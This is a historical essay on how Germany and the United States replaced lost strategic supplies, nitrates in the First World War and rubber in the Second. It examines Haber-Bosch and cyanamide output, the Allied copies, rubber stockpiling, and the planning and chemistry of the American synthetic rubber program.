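It is unclear how much each of these delivered that winter. Together they were not enough, so the army fired less than it wanted to. BASF's *1914*, a page of company history, describes a shortage of ammunition by the end of that year, and by March 1915 both sides were short of explosives for shells. Travis sees the shortage as one reason the German army turned to poison gas. Chlorine came from the dye factories and contained no nitrogen. Haber organized the first large-scale release of chlorine, near Ypres on 22 April 1915, a few weeks before Oppau produced any acid.

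### New cyanamide works and Leuna

Officials disagreed about which process to expand. Rathenau favored cyanamide, which companies had already perfected and which needed simpler equipment. Haber and Fischer favored BASF's process. Karl Helfferich, who became head of the treasury in the winter of 1914–15, had been on the board of Deutsche Bank, a large investor in cyanamide. The state eventually supported both processes.

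On 5 March 1915, the treasury commissioned Caro's company to build and run two state-owned cyanamide works, at Piesteritz on the Elbe and at Chorzów in Upper Silesia. Both were producing within ten months. By the end of the war, these two works could make 325,000 tons of cyanamide a year. Knapsack, Trostberg and a works at Waldshut, near the Swiss border, brought Germany's total capacity to 600,000 tons, about 17 times what it had been in 1912.

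Oppau's growth was less dramatic at first. By January 1916 it was making 80 tons of ammonia a day, up from 20 or 30 before the war. But BASF had planned before the war to make 130,000 tons of ammonium sulfate a year by the end of 1915, which would have taken about 92 tons of ammonia a day. So in its first year, the crash program did not get ahead of the prewar schedule for ammonia. It did add the acid plant, while the army was competing for workers and materials.

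At the end of 1915, Bosch began lobbying for a second Haber-Bosch plant. French aircraft had bombed Oppau in May, so he wanted a site deep inside the country. BASF chose Leuna, near Merseburg in central Germany, which also had water, gypsum and brown coal close by. Helfferich wanted the state to control ownership of the plant, but BASF refused. Under an agreement of 10 April 1916, the company agreed to pay for construction with the help of subsidies, and the government promised to buy the entire output.

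BASF began building Leuna on 19 May 1916 and continued through coal shortages and an exceptionally cold winter. The first trainload of ammonia left 344 days later, on 28 April 1917. Oppau had also taken about a year from the first installation of equipment, but it opened at 20 tons a day, whereas BASF designed Leuna's first stage for about 100. The company repeatedly enlarged its plans for Leuna during construction.

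In February 1919 a British mission under the chemist Harold Hartley inspected German chemical works. It estimated that in 1918 Germany had been making 650 tons of synthetic ammonia a day, 250 at Oppau and 400 at Leuna. The Leuna figure may include some capacity not yet in steady use, since it amounts to 146,000 tons a year and the expansion meant to bring the plant to 160,000 tons was not in service at the armistice.

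| Event | Date | Months from cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Rathenau's office opens | 13 August 1914 | −4 |
| Fischer recommends building | 1 October 1914 | −2 |
| Falklands battle | 8 December 1914 | 0 |
| BASF contract ready to sign | Mid-January 1915 | 1 |
| Treasury orders two cyanamide works | 5 March 1915 | 3 |
| BASF makes its first nitric acid from ammonia | May 1915 | 5 |
| Both new cyanamide works producing | End of 1915 | 13 |
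| Construction begins at Leuna | 19 May 1916 | 17 |
| First ammonia leaves Leuna | 28 April 1917 | 29 |
| Armistice | 11 November 1918 | 47 |

Counting from the outbreak of war instead would add about four months to each figure.

### Output by process

The best figures for German nitrogen production at a single point in the war come from a letter of 20 September 1916. Paul von Hindenburg had just taken over the army's general staff and wanted to double or even triple the production of some weapons. His office wrote to the chancellor demanding that farms give up nitrogen, and listed the country's monthly production as 8,000 tons from coke ovens, 5,000 from Oppau and 4,700 from cyanamide. The table compares each source's share of that total with its share in 1913, excluding imports, and with its share of estimated German capacity just after the war.

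| Source | 1913 | September 1916 | Postwar capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coke ovens and gasworks | 90% | 45% | 20% |
| Cyanamide | 6% | 27% | 20% |
| Haber-Bosch | 4% | 28% | 60% |

Travis describes the tonnages in the letter as ammonia, but they may be tons of nitrogen. The letter gives Leuna's expected initial output as 2,500 tons a month, or 30,000 a year. That is almost exactly the amount of nitrogen in 36,000 tons of ammonia, the plant's initial capacity according to his lecture paper. The shares are the same either way, but Germany was producing at 95 percent of its total 1913 consumption, imports included, if the tonnages are nitrogen, and at 79 percent if they are ammonia.

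So 21 months after the cut-off, Germany had replaced most of the tonnage it had lost, and by late 1918 it had well exceeded that amount. At Hartley's rates, Oppau and Leuna were fixing about 200,000 tons of nitrogen a year, and the cyanamide works had capacity for another 120,000. Even without coke-oven ammonia, the total was over 40 percent more than the whole country had used in 1913.

Yet the shortage continued, because the army's demand grew as fast as the supply. Germany made 36 million shells in 1916, four times as many as in 1915. On the day of Hindenburg's letter, officials met in Berlin with Haber and Caro and concluded that the country needed another 6,000 tons of nitrogen a month. The expansions they discussed would supply 4,300 tons of that: 1,500 from a new cyanamide works near Trostberg, 800 from enlarging the Chorzów plant, and 2,000 that Haber expected from BASF by the end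 of 1917.

Acid from the new plants was reaching explosives makers about five months after the cut-off. But if fertilizer also counts as an essential need, Germany still had not finished replacing the lost supply when the war ended, 47 months after the cut-off.

### The cost to farms

German farms used up to 200,000 tons of nitrogen in 1913, assuming about 23,000 tons of the national total went into explosives. The officials at the Berlin meeting said agriculture needed 50,000 tons a year and the new arrangement would leave only 30,000. Those planning figures are a quarter and about 15 percent of peacetime use, and farms may have received more. Travis also notes that most coke-oven ammonia went to agriculture. At the rate in Hindenburg's letter, that would have been at least 40,000 tons of nitrogen a year. Even so, farms got far less than before the war. In January 1918, after food shortages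 had caused serious unrest, the Prussian trade minister learned that farms could have some Haber-Bosch ammonia again.

The 40 percent fall in farm output that Harrison reports had several causes besides the loss of fertilizer. 1914-1918-online's *Food and Nutrition (Germany)* lists the loss of saltpeter alongside the loss of Russian wheat and Allied pressure on neutral countries to withhold food such as Danish dairy products. A Reuters report, *Failure of the 1917 Harvest in Germany* (1917), gave the same 40 percent figure for that year's harvest, but it was written in London during the war and deserves little weight on its own.

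Travis goes further and attributes much of the food shortage late in the war to the diversion of nitrogen from agriculture. He too names other causes, including the blockade, worn-out machinery, and shortages of coal and farm labor. None of these accounts separates the effect of nitrogen from the effects of the other causes.

In the winter of 1916–17, after a poor harvest, many Germans lived on turnips in place of potatoes. Hindenburg's demand cannot have caused that shortage, because he made it in late September 1916, when most of that year's crops had finished growing. It could only have affected harvests from 1917 on. The earlier diversion of nitrogen, which began in late 1914, could have reduced the harvests of both 1915 and 1916.

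### Did the Haber-Bosch process keep Germany in the war?

Many writers have said that Germany would have lost early without synthetic ammonia, but they disagree on when. The physicist Max Planck reportedly said in 1935 that without Haber's discovery the country would have collapsed within three months. The British chemist Herbert Levinstein wrote in 1923 that "Germany must have collapsed after the Marne but for Oppau." Victor Lefebure, a British gas warfare officer, put the date at the summer of 1915. Hartley thought that Germany probably could not have continued after 1916. Lord Moulton, who ran Britain's explosives supply, claimed that Germany had delayed the war until its Haber-Bosch plants were ready.

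The earliest dates are impossible because Oppau was making fertilizer until late 1914 and BASF had no acid plant for its ammonia until May 1915. The process therefore cannot have supplied munitions production in the first three months of the war. Bosch told Haber in August 1914 that he did not expect to expand Oppau much, which conflicts with Moulton's claim. Hartley's mission also found no sign that Germany had arranged before the war to use its dye factories for munitions.

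1914-1918-online still repeats the claim about 1915, though for synthetic nitrogen in general. Partington and Parker (1922) likewise wrote in *The Nitrogen Industry* that the Central Powers would have been quickly and completely defeated without the new fixation methods as a group. The statements Travis quotes give no tonnages. The best numerical support for them is the size of the nitrate stock, which would have run out within weeks at November's rate.

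By those numbers, Germany urgently needed another source of nitric acid, but not necessarily the Haber-Bosch process. The 20,000 tons of nitrate required for November 1914 contained about 3,100 tons of nitrogen. Supplying that from ammonia would have taken about 125 tons of ammonia a day, even with no losses. Oppau made 20 or 30 tons a day at the start of the war and had only reached 80 by January 1916, so it could not have met that requirement in 1915. At their 1913 rate, coke ovens and gasworks produced two and a half times the nitrogen required, though as ammonia, which still had to be converted to nitric acid.

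Ammonia oxidation was therefore the crucial advance in 1915. BASF's iron catalyst contributed a great deal to it, but the catalyst works equally well on ammonia from coke ovens. Without Haber-Bosch ammonia, the government could have diverted more ammonia from farms, which would have further reduced food production. If the supply had still fallen short, the first result would have been fewer shells, as in early 1915, and not necessarily defeat.

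The case that Germany depended on the Haber-Bosch process is stronger for the later part of the war. O'Connor argues in *Arsenal Of Chemistry* (2014) that nearly half of Germany's munitions depended on the process and that the war effort would have failed without it. That share is too high for September 1916, when the process supplied 28 percent of domestic nitrogen and the minutes of the Berlin meeting recorded that the extra nitrogen "cannot be achieved by one process alone." It is plausible for the last year and a half of the war. Until Leuna began shipping in April 1917, the process was one of several main sources of nitrogen, and Travis concludes that Germany came to depend on it only after that.

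Other processes would have struggled to take its place by 1918. To make 200,000 tons of nitrogen a year, Germany would have needed about a million tons of cyanamide on top of the 600,000 it already had capacity for. Cyanamide took more labor and much more electricity, and power shortages were already holding back the works. A shortage of brown coal closed an electric-arc acid plant at Muldenstein in early 1917. Hartley's version, in which Germany could fight until 1916 but not much longer, fits the output figures best.

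### The Allied copies

The Allies knew about the Haber-Bosch process and wanted it, but none had a working plant before the armistice. Britain set up a Nitrogen Products Committee in June 1916. Harold Greenwood, who led its work on ammonia, had studied catalysts with Haber just before the war, and his group made small amounts of ammonia in the laboratory at University College London. In March 1918 the government approved buying land for a plant at Billingham, in northeast England, but the site produced no nitrogen compounds before the fighting ended.

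In June 1916 the US Congress passed the National Defense Act, which included funding for nitrogen plants that could serve both munitions and farming. *Nitrogen Nation* (2016) notes that the federal government had done little advanced fertilizer research until then. In 1917 the government ordered two plants a few miles apart in northwestern Alabama.

*U.S. Nitrate Plant No. 1*, at Sheffield, was to use a modified Haber-Bosch process. The builder, General Chemical Company, had been studying high-pressure ammonia since 1913. It had partly finished the plant by September 1918, but had problems with the catalyst and with the quality of the converters (the high-pressure reactors). The plant never became fully operational, and the government abandoned it.

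*U.S. Nitrate Plant No. 2*, at Muscle Shoals, used the cyanamide process. A subsidiary of American Cyanamid, which already ran a cyanamide works at Niagara, broke ground on 3 February 1918. The project brought in 25,000 workers, who faced constant rain and the influenza epidemic. The plant started its carbide furnaces on 26 October and made its first nitric acid on 19 November, eight days after the armistice, and its first ammonium nitrate on 25 November. The government had expected 110,000 tons of ammonium nitrate a year, or 13 percent of all Allied explosives in 1919. It shut the plant early that year because demand had ended.

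The two plants make an unusually close comparison because the same government was building both in the same district at the same time. The company with operating experience went from bare ground to nitric acid in nine and a half months, while the company without it never got its plant to work properly. The German record is similar. BASF had spent four years on development and more than two years running Oppau before it built Leuna in 11 months. France, which had made cyanamide before the war, raised its output from 7,500 tons in 1913 to 100,000 tons in 1917.

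The Haber-Bosch process was hard to copy because the published science covered only a small part of what a builder had to know. BASF's patents left out detailed converter specifications, and the company kept the rest secret. A newcomer had to solve the same steel, catalyst and compressor problems that had occupied Bosch's team for years. Partington and Parker called the process "extremely complicated, expensive, and in many ways potentially dangerous." They thought cyanamide was the safest choice for an urgent war measure because companies had tested it thoroughly. Partington knew the difficulties at first hand because he had led the British committee's work on ammonia oxidation.

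Britain found it hard to copy Germany's ammonia plants even after winning the war. In the spring of 1919 the British chemical company Brunner, Mond sent a team that spent more than a month examining Oppau. The French officials running the site would not let anyone dismantle equipment to measure it. The team locked its notes and drawings in a railway car, and thieves sawed through the floor and took them. In December 1920 the company bought detailed drawings of Leuna from two Alsatian engineers who said they had worked with high-pressure plant there and at Oppau. The company began making ammonia at Billingham in 1923, seven years after Britain set up its nitrogen committee.

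The Allies also had less reason to hurry, because ships from Chile kept arriving. British nitrate imports, including some from India, rose from 199,000 tons in 1914 to 526,000 in 1918. The United States took 17 percent of Chile's exports in 1913 and 57 percent in 1918, according to 1914-1918-online. Britain created its nitrogen committee almost two years into the war, after submarines had begun sinking large numbers of merchant ships. The committee did not recommend building plants until after Germany began unrestricted submarine attacks in February 1917.

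Partington and Parker thought this reliance on Chile had been reckless. They wrote that by 1918 ships that should have carried food were carrying nitrate and finished explosives. But the supply never failed, and American companies went on making nitric acid from Chilean nitrate until well into the 1920s because it was still the cheapest raw material.

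## Synthetic rubber before Pearl Harbor, 1906–1941

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Germany and the Soviet Union had been making synthetic rubber in quantity for years. The United States used far more rubber than Germany did, and an American oil company held the American rights to the German process. Yet construction had not begun on any of the country's planned plants for butadiene, the main ingredient. The delay had some technical causes, but was mostly due to decisions about patents, prices and how much to spend on insurance against a cutoff.

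### Why tires needed natural rubber

Rubber is a mass of very long, tangled molecules. In natural rubber, each molecule is a chain of thousands of units of isoprene, a small hydrocarbon. The rubber tree, *Hevea brasiliensis*, links these units end to end, a process called polymerization. The chains uncoil when rubber stretches and coil up again when it is released. Raw rubber loses its shape under heat or pressure, so manufacturers vulcanize it by heating it with sulfur, which ties neighboring chains together.

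Chemists trying to imitate rubber worked mainly with isoprene and two close relatives:

**Isoprene: CH₂=C(CH₃)–CH=CH₂**

**Butadiene: CH₂=CH–CH=CH₂**

**Dimethylbutadiene: CH₂=C(CH₃)–C(CH₃)=CH₂**

All three can form long chains because their double bonds open and link up. But the tree joins every isoprene unit in the same orientation, which prewar chemists could not do. The regular chains line up and partly crystallize when stretched, which strengthens the rubber where the strain is greatest.

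Tires are a demanding use for synthetic rubber because they flex with every turn of the wheel. Synthetic tire rubber gives off more heat than natural rubber as it flexes and springs back, as Field notes in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (2025). Heat escapes least easily from thick tires, so airplane and heavy truck tires needed natural rubber throughout the war. Synthetic rubber also lacked tack, the stickiness that holds the layers of a tire together before vulcanization.

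### Methyl rubber

The German dye and drug company Bayer began working on synthetic rubber in 1906, when natural rubber was expensive and its price was rising. In 1909, with the price above 26 marks a kilogram, its chemist Fritz Hofmann presented the first sample of synthetic isoprene rubber, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). The material did not last well, and the next year Bayer turned to dimethylbutadiene, which gave a cheaper product called methyl rubber. The company's director had methyl rubber tires fitted to a car for Kaiser Wilhelm II. Then Asian plantations brought the price of natural rubber down, and Bayer went no further than a pilot plant.

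The British blockade revived the project in 1915. The easy way to make dimethylbutadiene used acetone and aluminum, which Germany needed for explosives and aircraft. PSLC's *Making Methyl Isoprene the German Way* describes the route chemists took instead. They started with calcium carbide, as the cyanamide works did, and converted it in steps to acetylene, acetaldehyde, acetic acid and calcium acetate. Heating calcium acetate gives acetone, and joining two acetone molecules and removing water gives dimethylbutadiene.

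Polymerization was so slow that each batch tied up chemical equipment for several months, the historian Peter Morris notes in Vaupel (2021), *Ersatzstoffe im Zeitalter der Weltkriege*. Bayer made about 2,500 tons in total from 1915 to 1918, according to *Synthetic Rubbers* (Wood, 1940), a review for the US National Bureau of Standards. The grade that formed at low temperature stretched much less than the others and suited rigid goods, such as the rubber battery cases that submarines needed. Gliech's *Rubber* (2015) lists these cases among the material's main uses.

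Morris judges that methyl rubber was about as good as factis, a substitute made from vegetable oil, and far worse than rubber reclaimed from old tires and scrap. It also cost far more than natural rubber, and its makers quickly abandoned it after the war. According to *Specific Properties of Artificial [Buna] Rubber*, the wartime shortage forced the process into factories before the laboratory work was ready. Production began within about a year of the blockade but never came close to covering essential needs.

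### Buna-S

German companies resumed research in 1925 because Britain was restricting rubber exports from its colonies to raise the price. That year Bayer, BASF, Hoechst and others merged into IG Farben. Its chemists switched to butadiene and at first polymerized it with sodium. The name "Buna" comes from these two ingredients.

Two changes turned Buna into a tire rubber. The chemists mixed butadiene with styrene, another hydrocarbon, so that both entered the same chains. The resulting rubber, Buna-S, was 20 to 40 percent styrene. The chemists also ran the reaction in an emulsion, with the ingredients dispersed as droplets in water. This was much faster than the old method and produced a milky liquid like natural latex.

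Wood collected strength measurements for rubbers vulcanized with carbon black, the soot that tire makers add as reinforcement:

| Rubber | Tensile strength (kg per cm²) | Stretch at that strength |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 350 | 650% |
| Buna-S | 280 | 650% |
| Methyl rubber, hot process | 170 | 530% |
| Methyl rubber, cold process | 160 | 300% |

Buna-S had about four-fifths of natural rubber's strength, and methyl rubber had less than half. Most of the figures for the synthetic rubbers came from manufacturers' own laboratories, and the test conditions may have differed.

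Buna-S was too stiff for the German rubber companies' machines. In 1937 IG Farben found that heating it in air for an hour or two at 130 to 150 °C softened it enough to process, though the treatment also weakened it. During the war, the company improved the recipe and no longer needed this step.

IG Farben made butadiene from coal and lime, again by way of carbide, acetylene and acetaldehyde. The net result of the last steps was:

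**2CH₃CHO + H₂ → C₄H₆ + 2H₂O**

The carbide furnaces used a great deal of electricity. The Soviet Union made its butadiene from alcohol, which it fermented from grain or potatoes:

**2C₂H₅OH → C₄H₆ + 2H₂O + H₂**

Neither government cared much about the price. Adolf Hitler remembered methyl rubber as a success and once expressed dismay that Germany had given it up. IG Farben would have been content making a profitable specialty rubber on a small scale, but at the Nuremberg rally in September 1935, Hitler unexpectedly announced a synthetic rubber factory. The company opened a small plant at Schkopau, in central Germany, in April 1936 and began building a full-scale one a year later. The larger plant reached full production by the summer of 1939, almost four years after the announcement and a little over two years after construction began. IG Farben was working in peacetime, with Hitler's backing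 and a decade of prior research.

By early 1942, the Soviet Union had been producing synthetic rubber on a large scale for about ten years. German output rose from about 20,600 tonnes in 1939 to a peak of 114,200 in 1943, and was still well below that peak in 1941. The peak exceeded Germany's highest annual rubber imports of the mid-1930s, which were just under 100,000 tonnes. Germany still needed some natural rubber, and used its own stocks, seized French stocks, and shipments that came across Siberia until it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. IG Farben's fourth synthetic rubber plant, at Auschwitz, used camp prisoners as forced labor and was still unfinished when the company abandoned it in January 1945.

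### Standard Oil and IG Farben

American companies had little commercial reason to make synthetic rubber for tires. In 1940 natural rubber cost about 20 cents a pound, and the cheapest synthetic cost about twice as much. Companies sold synthetic rubber mainly for jobs that natural rubber did badly, such as resisting oil. Goodyear built and tested a synthetic tire in 1937, the first made in America according to the Library of Congress's *The Synthetic Rubber Project*, but it remained an experiment.

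The German process reached the United States through a deal about gasoline. Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted IG Farben's methods of making fuel with hydrogen, partly in case crude oil ran short. Solo dates the main agreements to 1927 and 1929. Standard gave IG Farben more than half a million of its own shares in exchange for control of the fuel processes outside Germany. Each company promised to stay out of the other's business. For processes that made chemicals from oil, they set up a joint company, Jasco, in which the company that invented a process would hold five-eighths of the rights to it and the other company three-eighths.

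This arrangement did not cover rubber made from coal. But in the 1930s IG Farben developed ways to make butadiene from oil and gas, which gave Standard a minority share in synthetic rubber. Standard saw a chance to sell refinery by-products to tire makers. One of IG Farben's directors suggested selling the rubber patents to the cartel that controlled natural rubber instead. Frank Howard, who ran Standard's research and its dealings with the Germans, objected.

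After war broke out in September 1939, Standard and IG Farben divided their joint patents. Standard received the rights for the United States and the British and French empires, and IG Farben kept the rights for the rest of the world. In 1940 IG Farben refused to tell Standard how it carried out polymerization, although Standard had been sharing its own research on butyl, a different synthetic rubber. Standard could therefore legally make Buna-S but lacked some of the operating knowledge, much as Allied builders in the First World War had BASF's ammonia patents without its converter designs.

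In January 1940 Standard proposed a rubber company to use the patents, in which it would own 51 percent and tire makers could buy the rest. It dropped the idea three months later, apparently for fear of an antitrust suit, and then abandoned a plan to share licenses. Goodyear and Goodrich had their own synthetic rubbers, which Standard regarded as versions of Buna-N, an oil-resistant relative of Buna-S. In 1941 Standard served both companies with notices of patent infringement. Time magazine reported early the next year that the owners had pooled their patents on 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor.

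These disputes probably delayed private industry by several months in 1940. Solo adds that Standard's patents may have discouraged others from developing processes that did not use petroleum. But companies submitted construction proposals to the government in January 1941, while the patent questions were still open, and the government decided not to pay for them. Patents therefore do not explain why nobody was building butadiene plants at the end of that year.

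### Buying and storing rubber

Apart from using less rubber and reclaiming more, the U.S. government had three ways to prepare for losing Asia's supply. It could stockpile natural rubber, grow another rubber-bearing plant at home, or build factories to make synthetic rubber.

Stockpiling rubber was the simplest option. At the end of 1939, American stocks were 125,800 long tons (2,240 pounds each), enough for about two and a half months. Senator James Byrnes had suggested stockpiling 825,000 tons that April, mainly as protection against higher prices. In June 1939, the government agreed to trade cotton to Britain for about 90,000 tons. When France fell in June 1940, federal agencies had spent only $13 million of the $100 million Congress had approved for strategic materials, according to an earlier version of *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (Field, 2023).

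On 28 June 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency controlled by Jesse Jones, created the Rubber Reserve Company and made it the country's sole rubber buyer. The company arranged to buy 100,000 to 150,000 tons from the cartel by the end of the year, provided the market price stayed between 18 and 20 cents a pound. By the end of November, less than 25,000 tons had arrived.

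Buying then sped up. The United States imported over a million tons of rubber in 1941 and used about 781,000, and its stocks reached 533,344 tons by the end of the year. A warehouse fire in Fall River, Massachusetts, had destroyed at least 15,000 tons in October. Jones reportedly said, "Good thing we have it insured," but insurance money could not have replaced the rubber after the cut-off. The stock peaked at 634,152 tons in April 1942, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

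### Guayule

Guayule is a desert shrub whose stems and leaves contain rubber. In 1910 wild guayule from Mexico supplied 19 percent of the raw material for American rubber goods. The Mexican Revolution then disrupted the industry, and its main company began growing the plant in Texas, Arizona and California.

In 1930 the Army sent Major Dwight D. Eisenhower to inspect these operations. He warned that a rubber shortage would quickly become acute if an enemy cut the sea routes to Southeast Asia, and he proposed subsidizing 400,000 acres of guayule, which would yield about 71,400 tons a year, or about 9 percent of what the country used in 1941. The sources still accessible in Africa and Latin America could supply only enough each year for two weeks of use, so his plan would have more than tripled the supply left after a cut-off.

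The company had told Eisenhower that growing guayule would be profitable if rubber sold for more than 12 cents a pound, but by 1932 the price had fallen to 3.4 cents. The Army did nothing with his report. Guayule takes four years to mature, so growers needed to plant by early 1938 to have a crop ready in early 1942. Congress voted $45 million for guayule in March 1942, after Singapore had fallen. Farmers soon wanted to switch to more profitable crops, and growers eventually plowed most of the guayule under.

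Field estimates that if growers had planted 100,000 acres of guayule a year from 1935, it would have supplied 428,400 tons of rubber by the end of the war, equal to about a third of the synthetic rubber the country actually made. Half of that would have been in storage by April 1942, raising the peak stock by a third.

### The plan for synthetic plants

When Howard visited the Army and Navy Munitions Board in January 1939, he found no sign of a plan for what to do if the country lost its supply of natural rubber. He returned that autumn with Standard's proposal for a joint company. The board offered a supportive letter but no money.

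The fall of France made officials more receptive. In July 1940 a committee under the new National Defense Advisory Commission recommended building plants to make 100,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. It got this number by adding up how much companies said they would like to build. In September Edward Stettinius, who ran the commission's raw materials division, warned Roosevelt that the plants would take 18 months.

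The commission had no construction funds, so it went to Jones. In November he asked the oil and rubber executives, "What do you think can be done for about $30 million?" He settled on $25 million, enough for about 40,000 tons a year. The companies submitted their proposals by the January deadline, but Jones halted the program in February.

His deputy, William Clayton, told Howard in a memorandum that the rubber "in sight" would last three years even if imports stopped at once. This is hard to reconcile with the figures. Counting back from the end of 1941 gives a stock of roughly 300,000 tons at the start of that year, less than six months' supply at the 1940 rate of use. To make that last three years, Americans would have had to cut their use by about 85 percent. Clayton may have counted rubber not yet delivered, but a cut-off would have eliminated that supply first.

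In March, after companies protested, the RFC proposed four small demonstration plants. Each could make 2,500 tons of rubber a year but would run at only a quarter of that rate, and the plan included no butadiene plants. Howard replied that engineers could not learn to run the process from paper designs. The companies expected to need 24 to 30 months to reach substantial production.

On 9 May 1941, with German armies advancing in the Balkans and North Africa, William Knudsen of the Office of Production Management told Jones to go ahead with 40,000 tons and to keep open the possibility of 100,000 or 200,000. Jones agreed, but authorized only 15,000 tons of butadiene capacity. In September the RFC ordered Standard to stop engineering work on a butadiene plant at Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Jones later testified that the agency had found it could buy butadiene instead, but he did not name a supplier.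 Standard continued the work at its own expense.

If Jones had approved the 100,000-ton plan in November 1940, it would have delivered rubber by May 1942 according to Stettinius's estimate, or between November 1942 and May 1943 according to the companies'. At full output, it would have supplied only 13 percent of 1941 consumption. It would have helped more by giving the country working butadiene plants to copy when it needed a much larger program.

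### Would a stockpile have been cheaper?

Field argues that the government could have avoided the synthetic program altogether by buying more natural rubber before the war. He compares the cost of the wartime program, which made about 1.34 million long tons, with the cost of storing the same amount of natural rubber.

| | Stockpile | Synthetic program |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | $600 million for rubber at 20 cents a pound | $700 million for 51 plants |
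| Later costs | $180 million for warehousing | $1,460 million for two years' operation |
| Total | $780 million | $2,160 million |

The price assumption is slightly low, but correcting it does not change the result. Rubber averaged 20.1 cents a pound in 1940 and 22.4 cents in 1941. Each additional cent adds about $30 million to the cost of the stockpile, so it would have cost $72 million more at the 1941 price. The two options cost the same only if rubber averages about 66 cents. Field may also have overestimated warehousing costs, since he allows $120 a ton for moving rubber in and out, which equals 20 years' rent at the same rates.

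It is less certain that the government could have bought so much. Asian plantations had spare capacity, but an extra 1.34 million tons is 30 percent more than all the rubber the United States imported in 1941. Field does not separately account for the ships needed to carry it, which were already scarce. He does cite the columnist Drew Pearson, who reported that Jones wasted shipping in 1941 by refusing to pay for rail freight from San Francisco, so ships carried rubber on through the Panama Canal to New York.

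The extra purchases would also have brought the stock to almost two million tons, but the highest government target Field found under discussion was one million.

Buying earlier would have eased the shipping problem, but stored rubber has a recommended life of three to five years. In peacetime, the government could have used the oldest rubber first and replaced it. After the cut-off, rubber bought in 1941 would have been about four years old by 1945, which is acceptable but leaves little margin. The 1939 cotton deal barred the United States from releasing its rubber for seven years except in a major war emergency. If later contracts had copied that rule without allowing for replacement, some rubber could have spoiled in the warehouse.

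A million-ton stock is a more realistic alternative. It would have taken about 366,000 tons more than the actual peak, which would have cost about $164 million, excluding storage. At the 1943 rate of use, under rationing, the extra rubber would have lasted nine months. The country would still have needed synthetic rubber, but it could have waited longer for the plants.

### The case for Jones

Field holds Jones largely responsible for the small stockpile and the late start on butadiene. Field writes that Jones doubted that a cut-off was likely, expected Latin America to make up much of any loss, and held out for lower prices. Herbert Feis, then at the State Department, also complained that Jones's price limits had blocked larger purchases.

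Jones replied in his memoirs that if he had bid a few cents more, growers would have held back their rubber, hoping for a further rise. He pointed out that the United States had built the largest rubber stock any country had ever held, and wrote, "We did get all that was available." The slow deliveries of 1940 give some support to his claim that no more rubber was available. But in September 1940 he had told Roosevelt that the growers were "extremely anxious to sell" and did not want America to build synthetic plants, which suggests he had more bargaining power than he later admitted. The average price in 1940 was also slightly above the 20-cent limit in his contract, so the limit may have prevented some purchases.

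Other writers have been kinder to Jones. Bascom Timmons's 1956 account largely clears him, though Timmons was the Washington correspondent of a newspaper Jones owned. Field describes Jonathan Marshall's 1995 book as more sympathetic, and faults Maury Klein's 2013 history for overlooking Jones's delays. Klein wrote that nearly everyone thought synthetic plants would cost less than a year's supply of rubber. At 20 cents a pound, a year's supply at the 1941 rate would have cost about $350 million, and the plants eventually cost twice that.

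Roosevelt initially shared Jones's doubts about synthetic rubber, and Jones had no responsibility for guayule or for the money left unspent before June 1940. Solo, who is generally critical of Jones, concedes that nobody at the time could easily have shown that 100,000 tons was a better target than 40,000. That is a reasonable defense of the smaller program, but it does not justify halting the program in February 1941 or ordering Standard to stop work on a butadiene plant less than three months before Pearl Harbor.

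## The American synthetic rubber program, 1942–1945

When the Baruch committee reported on 10 September 1942, five months after the cut-off, the United States had not finished a single large synthetic rubber plant. The committee began by comparing the rubber the country would have with what it would need over 18 months:

| July 1942 to December 1943 | Long tons |
|---|---|
| Natural rubber in stock on 1 July 1942 | 578,000 |
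| Expected imports | 53,000 |
| Total available | 631,000 |
| Essential demand, with no tires for private cars | 842,000 |
| Deficit | 211,000 |

Demand averaged about 46,800 tons a month and imports about 2,900, so the country would draw about 43,800 tons a month from its stock. By the reserve-time formula, the stock of 578,000 tons would last 13.2 months, until early August 1943. Dividing the full 631,000 tons by monthly demand gives 13.5 months, which is slightly too long because it counts imports before they arrive.

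Conant and colleagues wanted to hold back 120,000 tons as working inventory: 50,000 tons as a month's supply for American manufacturers, 4,000 for Canadian ones, and 66,000 for Britain in case the enemy interrupted Atlantic shipping. Excluding this inventory, the stock would last only ten and a half months, until the middle of May. To cover the deficit and keep the working inventory, the new plants had to deliver 331,000 tons by the end of 1943.

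### From alcohol or oil to tires

Most of the program's output was to be GR-S, the government's name for Buna-S, a rubber made from butadiene and styrene. Butadiene was harder to get. American chemical companies already sold styrene, but they had never made butadiene on anything like the necessary scale.

One source of butadiene was alcohol. The Soviet process converted alcohol in a single step, whereas the American one, from the company Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, took two. The plant first removed hydrogen from some of the alcohol to make acetaldehyde, then combined the acetaldehyde with more alcohol:

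**C₂H₅OH → CH₃CHO + H₂**

**CH₃CHO + C₂H₅OH → C₄H₆ + 2H₂O**

By these equations, making a ton of butadiene takes at least 1.7 tons of alcohol. Distillers could ferment the alcohol from grain or molasses, and chemical companies could make it from ethylene, a refinery gas.

The other main source was petroleum. When refineries crack heavy oil to make gasoline, they also produce butylene, which has two more hydrogen atoms than butadiene. Butane, which is plentiful in natural gas, has four more. A hot catalyst can remove the extra hydrogen from either:

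**C₄H₈ → C₄H₆ + H₂**

**C₄H₁₀ → C₄H₆ + 2H₂**

Standard Oil's process made butadiene from straight-chain butylene, also called normal butene. Some accounts, including Field's, wrongly name the starting material as isobutylene, which has the same formula but a branched chain of carbon atoms. The chemistry appendix by Conant and colleagues explains that isobutylene cannot be turned into butadiene. Isobutylene was the main ingredient of Standard's butyl rubber. The error does not undermine Field's point that the rubber program competed with aviation fuel, since refiners used both gases to make high-octane gasoline.

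Styrene came from benzene and ethylene:

**C₆H₆ + C₂H₄ → C₈H₁₀**

**C₈H₁₀ → C₈H₈ + H₂**

A third plant mixed three parts butadiene with one part styrene by weight and polymerized them in an emulsion, as IG Farben did. A styrene molecule weighs almost twice as much as a butadiene molecule, so the chains contained nearly six butadiene units for each styrene unit. The government measured butadiene in short tons of 2,000 pounds and rubber in long tons, and expected 100 short tons of butadiene to yield about 110 long tons of GR-S.

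Tire makers then had to mill the rubber, mix in carbon black and other ingredients, build the tire and vulcanize it. In tests the committee collected, factories mixed GR-S 40 to 70 percent as fast as natural rubber, though vulcanizing took no longer. GR-S treads lasted about 90 percent as many miles as natural rubber treads. Manufacturers could make ordinary car tires entirely from GR-S.

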